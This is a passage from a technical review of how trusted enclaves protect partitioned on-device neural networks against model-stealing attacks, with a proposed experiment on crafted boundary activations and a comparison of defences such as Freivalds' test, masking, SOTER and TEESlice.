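| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Exposed weights | Model inputs | Under 1% of the training set | Labels | Accurate substitute |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Exposed weights and unmasked activations | Model inputs | At most 1% of the training set | Labels | Accurate substitute |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Disguised weights and activations | Model inputs | Unlimited | Labels | Original weights, but the paper runs no attack |
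| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Disguised weights and everything else outside the enclave | Model inputs | 500 to 30,000 | Final outputs | Accurate substitute |
| Saini and colleagues, 2026 | All traffic between enclave and GPU | Chosen vectors | Roughly one per input of the layer | Masked vectors | Secret ordering of the weights |
| Liu and colleagues on ArrowCloak, 2026 | Disguised weights | Nothing | None | None | Original weights |

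None of these evaluations varies the source of the activations while keeping the query budget fixed. Only Saini and colleagues send chosen vectors directly into an enclave, but they attack a masking step with a secret reordering rather than a block of trained layers.

Sun and colleagues come close to testing how much an attacker gains from reading activations at the boundary. Their system, TensorShield, masks only the activations that would help an attacker work out whether an image was in the training set, and leaves the others at the boundary readable. Substitute models trained against TensorShield were on average only 1.03 times as accurate as those trained against a fully shielded model. These substitutes were trained on labels alone, so the figure doesn't cover an attacker who also trains on the readable activations. The paper describes model stealing as querying with "carefully crafted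 samples", but when Sun and colleagues simulate the attack to decide what to shield, they pick images at random from a validation set.

Mao and colleagues support their defence with a mathematical proof and a comparison of weight statistics before and after the weights are disguised. Their experiments measure speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage. Their enclave handles only the model's input and output, so the model has no shielded middle segment to attack.

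Zheng and colleagues measured how the results of an attack on CIFAR-100 changed across nine query budgets between 500 and 30,000. They also gave the attacker between 1 and 10% of the training data. Averaged over their tests, substitutes for an unprotected model were 2.60 times as accurate as those for a fully shielded one, and substitutes for a model protected by SOTER were 2.25 times as accurate.

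Both multiples are much lower than in the 2023 benchmark, probably because a larger budget helps the attacker most when the whole model is hidden. But SOTER's multiple was 87% of the unprotected model's in the newer test, almost the same as the 88% in the older one. The models and datasets differed, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose scored 0.56, meaning the attacker did worse than against a fully shielded model. The defence is still no stronger than full shielding, because an attacker who found that the disguised weights were misleading could ignore them, start from the public model and get back to 1.00. The manuscript's abstract still has an unfilled placeholder next to the overhead figure, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

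Two reviews from 2026 suggest that few researchers study this kind of theft. Huang and colleagues sort model stealing on phones into static analysis of app files, dynamic analysis of running apps, and side channels. They have no category for queries at an enclave's boundary. The only attack on partitioned models they list under stealing is ArrowMatch, which compares weights.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. This imbalance might help explain why defence papers reuse an existing attack. Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all use Knockoff Nets, which was designed for models that reveal only their final output.

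### The missing experiment

The experiments on split federated learning compared sources of queries under a fixed query budget, but only with images as inputs and gradients as outputs. In a direct test, attackers would send different kinds of activations to the same shielded segment, and each would see the same type of output and have the same number of queries.

| Source of the activations | How the attacker makes them | What the comparison would reveal |
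|---|---|---|
| Random real data | Runs photographs through the exposed front layers | The baseline for an attacker who only reads |
| Selected real data | Computes activations for many photographs locally and sends the most varied | How much choosing helps without write access |
| Perturbed real data | Adds small changes to real activations | Whether writing helps close to the activation manifold |
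| Noise | Draws numbers with the mean and covariance of real activations | Whether the substitute benefits from leaving the manifold |
| Algebraic choice | Sends sparse patterns, opposite pairs or searches for kinks | How much full control helps |

The selected photographs are an important control. If crafted activations beat random photographs but not selected ones, the gain comes from choosing queries well, which doesn't require write access. Another useful control would be nonsensical images that the attacker optimises to produce unusual activations at the boundary. These would separate the benefit of using queries unlike real data from the benefit of writing activations directly.

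The query budgets would have to include values near the theoretical minimum, which is 12 queries for a 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels and a 14 × 14 map. At 10,000 queries, an attacker using random photographs might already copy the layer almost perfectly, so all five attackers could look equally good.

With a ReLU, crafted queries and photographs could give different results at smaller query budgets. If a filter is active at 10% of positions in real data, one photograph gives about 20 usable equations, so the attacker needs at least 118 photographs to solve for the filter's 2,305 unknowns. With opposite pairs and a small bias, the filter would be active at about half of all positions, and about 24 queries could be enough. This predicts a roughly fivefold saving if an accurate copy has to reproduce that filter, but almost no saving for a filter that is already active at half the positions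 on photographs.

The experiment should also test segments of different lengths, such as one convolution, two convolutions with ReLUs and a whole transformer block, because the benefit of writing crafted activations may shrink after the first layer or two. A result for a single convolution wouldn't show this.

#### Scoring the copies

Fidelity on real data should be the main score. The experimenter would put each substitute between the exposed layers and test the complete model on new photographs. The substitute's error in reproducing the segment's output would be a useful second measure, because labels can agree even when activations differ considerably.

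Parameter error needs a separate score, since weights closer to the original's don't always make a better copy. Before comparing weights, the experimenter would have to match the order and scale of the hidden neurons. The score makes sense only for substitutes with the same architecture as the original.

The recovery method also matters, because algebraic queries suit equation-solving while photographs may suit ordinary training. If each attacker used only one method, a difference in their results could come from the methods rather than the queries. It would be fairer to try both methods on every set of queries and report the better result for each.

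The most useful summary would be the number of queries each attacker needs to reach a fixed fidelity, such as 95% agreement with the original. Dividing the number for selected photographs by the number for crafted activations would show how many times fewer queries an attacker needs with write access. Repeating the experiment several times with different random starting weights would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

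#### Precision and access

A full-precision version would show what an attacker can do by sending and reading 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit version would be closer to many models on phones. If the enclave accepts only nonnegative 8-bit inputs, the attacker cannot send opposite pairs and has to use sparse nonnegative patterns. The experimenter could then measure what share of the integer weights each attacker recovers exactly.

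A further version would let the attacker write the segment's input but see only the model's final label, not the segment's output. It would need many more queries because each label carries so little information. Repeating it with confidence scores would show how much the result depends on what the app displays.

The experiment can use an ordinary GPU instead of a real enclave to run the segment, as long as the attack program sees only the tensors that a device's owner could see. ResNet-18 and GPT-2 are public, so the experimenter would know the true weights and could easily measure the parameter error.

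## How can an enclave refuse crafted activations or make them useless?

An enclave can refuse crafted activations by checking that each activation came from the exposed front layers. This stops an attacker from directly choosing the segment's inputs, but the attacker can still read its inputs and outputs, which is more useful for stealing the weights when the segment is short. To protect the weights, the designer also has to hide the segment's outputs or arrange the model so that access to the boundary is of no use to an attacker.

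### Checking where an activation came from

The simplest check is for the enclave to run the front layers itself and compare the results. If it does so for every query, running those layers on the GPU saves no time.

Spot checks take less computation than checking every query. Suppose the enclave recomputes a random 1% of queries and shuts down permanently if it finds a mismatch. An attacker who sends 513 crafted activations, enough for a linear layer with 512 inputs, has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding every check. But a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels may need only one query, which has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

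In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check a matrix multiplication. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, used it to check layers that an enclave hands to a GPU. For a linear layer y = Wx, the enclave picks a secret list of random numbers s, one for each output, and computes t = Wᵀs in advance. (If the layer has biases, the enclave subtracts them from y first.) For each query, it then checks whether

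s · y = t · x.

A correct result always passes. In the thermometer model, layer 1 computes (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) before its ReLUs. If s is (4, 7, 2), then t is (6, 9). For the readings (2, 1), the GPU should return (2, 1, 3), and both sides equal 21. If the owner substitutes (0, 0, 1), the left side is 2 instead of 21, so the enclave rejects the result.

A wrong result passes only if its error e satisfies s · e = 0. Here e is (−2, −1, −2), so the owner needs 2s₁ + s₂ + 2s₃ = 0. For any s₁ and s₃, at most one value of s₂ satisfies this. If the enclave draws s₂ from N equally likely values, the owner succeeds with probability at most 1/N.

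Tramèr and Boneh drew from about a million values and checked each layer twice, so a wrong result has at most about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of passing. For a network with 50 layers, they put the chance of the enclave accepting a wrong result at less than 1 in 22 billion.

The check takes one multiplication for each number entering the layer and one for each number leaving it. For a ResNet-18 convolution with 64 input and output channels on a 56 × 56 map, this is about 401,000 multiplications, compared with 116 million to compute the layer. The overall gain is smaller because the enclave has other work to do. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, checking the GPU's work was 3.6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network in SGX.

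The test needs exact arithmetic because a GPU's rounding errors would make the two sides differ slightly. Tramèr and Boneh therefore converted weights and activations to integers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. The test also covers only linear layers, so the enclave must compute the ReLUs between them and receive the result of every front layer.

### Checks with known answers

In SOTER, Shen and colleagues use hidden test inputs to check the GPU's work. Before the model runs, the enclave prepares ten random inputs for each operation it will hand to the GPU and computes the correct outputs. Later, it combines some of these inputs using random coefficients and sends the combined input to the GPU along with the real activation. Because the operation is linear, the enclave can check the GPU's output against the same combination of the stored outputs. For example, if input a gives 3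 and input b gives 5, then 2a + b must give 11.

These checks took about a tenth of the total running time, for example 4.6 of 45 milliseconds for the image classifier VGG19. They caught all 10,000 attacks in the experiment, 99.9% of them within ten checks, and raised no false alarms.

However, those attacks randomly altered the parameters on the GPU, which can also corrupt the answers to the test questions. An owner who wants to send a crafted activation can leave the parameters alone and replace only the real result. If they can't tell which of two tensors is real, they will guess correctly half the time.

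The enclave's response to a wrong guess therefore matters a lot. Shen and colleagues suggest that SOTER can stop and set itself up again with new secrets, so an owner who guesses wrong loses only time. If the enclave shut down permanently instead, an owner guessing at random would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten crafted activations through.

Saini and colleagues found in February 2026 that reusing precomputed secrets undermines such checks.

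Known-answer checks also work less well for a plain middle segment. The exposed front layers contain ReLUs, so together they aren't linear and the enclave can't combine stored answers. It would need a new stored answer for each check or have to test each linear layer separately.

### What the owner can do after verification

Even perfect verification only limits the owner to the reachable set, because they can still choose the model's input, which doesn't have to be real data. In the thermometer model, they can type in (5, −3), and the activation (5, 0, 2) will pass every check because layer 1 did produce it.

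The enclave can reduce this freedom by collecting the input itself. In VECODI, Kiri and colleagues' system for microcontrollers, isolated code reads the sensor and immediately runs the model, so other software on the device can't substitute an input. An owner could presumably still hold pictures in front of a camera, but would control each pixel much less precisely.

Like authenticated shares in secure inference, these checks stop tampering but don't hide anything. An attacker who can read a linear layer's outputs may still be able to copy the layer using varied photographs, so verification alone is a weak defence.

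### Hiding what leaves the enclave

Suppose the GPU must compute layer 4 of the thermometer model without seeing the layer's input, (0, 4). In Tramèr and Boneh's method, the enclave adds a random mask, say (5, 2), and sends the GPU the sum, (5, 6). The GPU returns (21, 17). The enclave has already computed the layer's output for the mask alone, (17, 9), and subtracts it to get the correct scores, (4, 8). In the real system, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so the masked values reveal nothing about the original ones.

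The mask is useless if the app then displays the scores, because the owner knows layer 4's weights and can solve 3v₁ + v₂ = 4 and v₁ + 2v₂ = 8 to recover (0, 4). The same method should work for the standard ResNet-18, whose last layer turns 512 numbers into 1,000 scores. The enclave should therefore return only the label.

Computing a mask's effect also takes as much work as computing the layer, and the enclave needs a new mask for every inference. Tramèr and Boneh suggest preparing masks in advance, which suits a device that receives requests at irregular intervals, but a camera that runs its model continuously would soon use them up. Even without counting the preparation, adding masks to verification cut the speed-up for VGG16 from about 20 times to 10.7 times.

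Attention in transformers is harder to mask because it multiplies two activations together. If the enclave masks q with r and k with m, the GPU computes

(q + r)(k + m) = qk + qm + rk + rm.

The enclave can prepare only rm in advance, and computing qm and rk takes at least as much work as computing qk directly. The extended version of TEESlice, by Li and colleagues, replaces some attention modules with simpler ones that only multiply activations by fixed weights. Replacing all of them would make the model much worse, so training determines which ones to replace.

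### Sending data only into the enclave

An enclave that returns only the final label has no intermediate output to mask. Liu and colleagues built MirrorNet this way, training a full-size network for the open processor together with a small companion network for the enclave. The companion receives part of the open network's intermediate results, combines its own scores with the open network's, and returns only the label.

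This added 0.99% overhead for VGG-7, a small image classifier, on a Raspberry Pi. A thief could copy only the open network without sending any queries, and the copy would still partly work, though its accuracy would be up to 18.6 percentage points lower.

TBNet, by Liu and colleagues, moves more of the model's knowledge into the enclave. The open processor and the enclave each run a version of the network, and after every layer the enclave adds the open version's results to its own. TBNet removes less important channels from both versions in rounds, then restores the last round of channels removed from the open version so that it doesn't reveal the enclave version's exact size. Compared with running the original model entirely in the enclave, TBNet reduced secure memory use by a factor of up to 2.45, but was at most 1.22 times faster.

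Both designs hide the shielded layers' outputs from the owner, so the owner can't solve for a layer directly. But the open processor still supplies the activations, and the one-way flow alone doesn't prevent the owner from replacing them. The owner can send a crafted activation and see whether the label changes.

The owner may gain more from choosing activations here than in a segment with readable outputs, because labels reveal much more when the queries are well chosen, as in the binary search for a threshold. The enclave could prevent the owner from choosing activations by applying Freivalds' test to the open network, but it would then have to receive the full result of every open layer.

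### Looking for suspicious activations

The enclave could also inspect the activations themselves. Checking their signs and ranges takes the least computation. No number should be negative after a ReLU, so the enclave can reject (−1, 0, 0) or change the −1 to 0. It can also cap large numbers, as an 8-bit boundary does automatically. But these checks don't stop (0, 0, 1) or the other tensors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which reveal a linear layer's weights.

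Capping is safer than rejecting, because rejection can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose each activation has 100,352 numbers, and one number in a million exceeds the permitted range on real data. If the numbers were independent, the enclave would reject almost 10% of real queries.

A stricter check would measure how far each activation lies from the activation manifold. This is easy in the thermometer model, where the enclave can require the third number to be the sum of the first two, and the first two to be within a degree of each other. These rules reject (0, 0, 1) and also (5, 0, 2), which verification would accept.

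A real network has no such simple rule. The enclave could project each activation onto the main principal components of real activations and measure how much is left over. But for an activation of 100,352 numbers, 100 components contain about 10 million numbers, almost as many as all of ResNet-18's weights. A designer with room for them could instead use most of that memory to shield more layers.

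False alarms are also a problem. Zhang and colleagues take 30 images a second as the minimum speed for a real-time service, which comes to about 2.6 million queries a day. A detector that wrongly flags one real activation in 100,000 would raise about 26 false alarms a day. The enclave would be unusable if it shut down at the first alarm, so it would have to wait for several alarms close together. An attacker could then avoid a shutdown by spreading crafted activations among real ones.

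#### Queries close to real data

Queries near the activation manifold are the hardest to flag. An attacker who runs varied photographs through the front layers sends only real activations, so a distance check can't distinguish these queries from ordinary ones. A threshold low enough to catch small changes to real activations would also flag unusual but genuine images, such as photographs taken in fog.

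The enclave can also look for patterns across queries. For instance, an attacker measuring slopes sends pairs of nearly identical activations. But a fixed camera pointed at an empty room also produces nearly identical successive activations.

Shen and colleagues mention PRADA, a detector that checks the distances between a model's inputs to catch attacks that use adversarial examples (images with small, deliberate changes). This is only indirect evidence about activations, which have different dimensions and distributions from inputs. An attacker can avoid the pattern PRADA looks for by sending unaltered photographs, and a similar detector for activations would probably have the same weakness.

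For SOTER's test questions, Shen and colleagues needed artificial activations that an attacker wouldn't recognise as tests. They combined stored tensors at random, and the distances between the results had the same bell-shaped distribution as those between normal queries. An attacker could mix real activations in a similar way to get past a detector that relies on distances alone.

#### Limiting the number of queries

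If the enclave limits the number of queries, it doesn't have to judge each activation. In VECODI, the enclave keeps the query count in protected storage and runs the model only if an authorised user has signed the request. Only the provider can raise the limit. Kiri and colleagues let the provider choose the limit, which must be high enough for normal use.

No practical query limit is low enough to protect a short segment with readable outputs. At 30 queries a second, a device sends 513 queries in 17 seconds. At that rate, the 3 million queries that the 2020 attack needed for a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons would take about 28 hours, so a limit could help more against attacks of that size. Limits are most useful when the enclave returns only labels, because an attacker then learns very little from each query.

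### Making the exposed layers worthless

In an ordinary partition, the company trains the model on private data and then decides which layers to expose. Zhang and colleagues reverse this order in TEESlice. They start with a public image classifier as the backbone and never change its weights, then train small private add-ons called slices:

1. Attach slices between nearby layers of the backbone. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer that it feeds into.
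2. Train the slices on private data, along with a number for each slice that controls how much it contributes.
3. Remove the slices that contribute least and train the rest again. Continue as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's.

When the model runs, the GPU computes the backbone's linear layers on masked activations. The enclave computes the slices and ReLUs, and can check the GPU's results with Freivalds' test.

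The exposed weights are already public, so copying them gives the attacker no private information. An owner who could read the slices' inputs and outputs at the boundary might still recover the slices with few queries, because they are small. The masks stop the owner from reading these values, and the checks stop the owner from returning crafted activations.

TEESlice's average multiple in the 2023 benchmark was 1.23, where 1 means as safe as full shielding. Li and colleagues later tested more models and got 1.32. They also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. When Zhang and colleagues tested BART on three language tasks, substitutes averaged 55.5% accuracy against TEESlice and 56.1% against full shielding.

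TEESlice needs much less computation in the enclave than earlier partitions. According to Li and colleagues, four earlier approaches had to shield 82 to 97% of the computation on average to protect against model stealing as well as full shielding does. TEESlice shielded 3.44%. Zhang and colleagues put its overhead at less than a tenth of that of earlier partitions.

On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, on average 18 times faster than running the whole model in SGX. The unprotected GPU processed 103 to 495. TEESlice spent about 3% of its time on the GPU, 40% on the slices and 36% on moving data.

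The main drawback is that a company can't apply TEESlice directly to a finished model, because it has to train the slices first. The average loss of accuracy was small, but ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.0% to 76.5%. The theft experiments also used only labels, so they don't show whether TEESlice resists boundary queries. That protection would have to come from the masks and checks, which depend on the enclave using fresh secrets.

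### Shielding the whole model

Running the whole model in protected hardware removes the exposed boundary in the middle, so the owner can't read or write the activations and sees only what the app returns. Side-channel attacks remain possible, but most of these designs exclude them from their threat models.

GPUs with their own enclaves avoid the slowness of CPU enclaves, but most are expensive server hardware. Li and colleagues put the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024. A GeForce RTX 4090, which lacks this protection, cost less than $2,000.

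Small devices can sometimes shield the whole model with little overhead. VECODI keeps the model in ordinary memory but blocks other software from reading that memory between runs and from interrupting a run. Kiri and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, on a single-core microcontroller, so the result doesn't carry over to a phone that runs a large model on a GPU.

Mao and colleagues' Amulet comes close to whole-model shielding without a protected GPU. The enclave disguises all the weights once and stores them in ordinary memory. For each query, it masks the input, lets the GPU run the entire disguised model, and unmasks the result. This took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected model, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. But the owner can send any tensor through the disguised layers, so the protection depends entirely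 on the disguise.

| Defence | Stops reading? | Stops writing? | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing every front layer, or Freivalds' test | No | Yes | Choose model inputs and read the segment's outputs |
| Hidden known-answer checks | No | Partly | Guess which tensors are real |
| Fresh masks alone | Yes | Partly | Shift hidden values by known amounts |
| One-way flow with only a label returned | Yes | No | Send crafted activations and see the label |
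| Sign and range checks | No | Partly | Send crafted activations within the permitted range |
| Distance and pattern detectors | No | Partly | Send queries close to real data |
| Query limits | No | No | Use the permitted number of queries |
| Private slices with masks and checks | Yes | Yes | Choose model inputs and see the label |
| Disguising the whole model | Yes, if the disguise holds | No | Run any tensor through the disguised layers |
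| Shielding the whole model | Yes | Yes | Choose model inputs and see the app's output |
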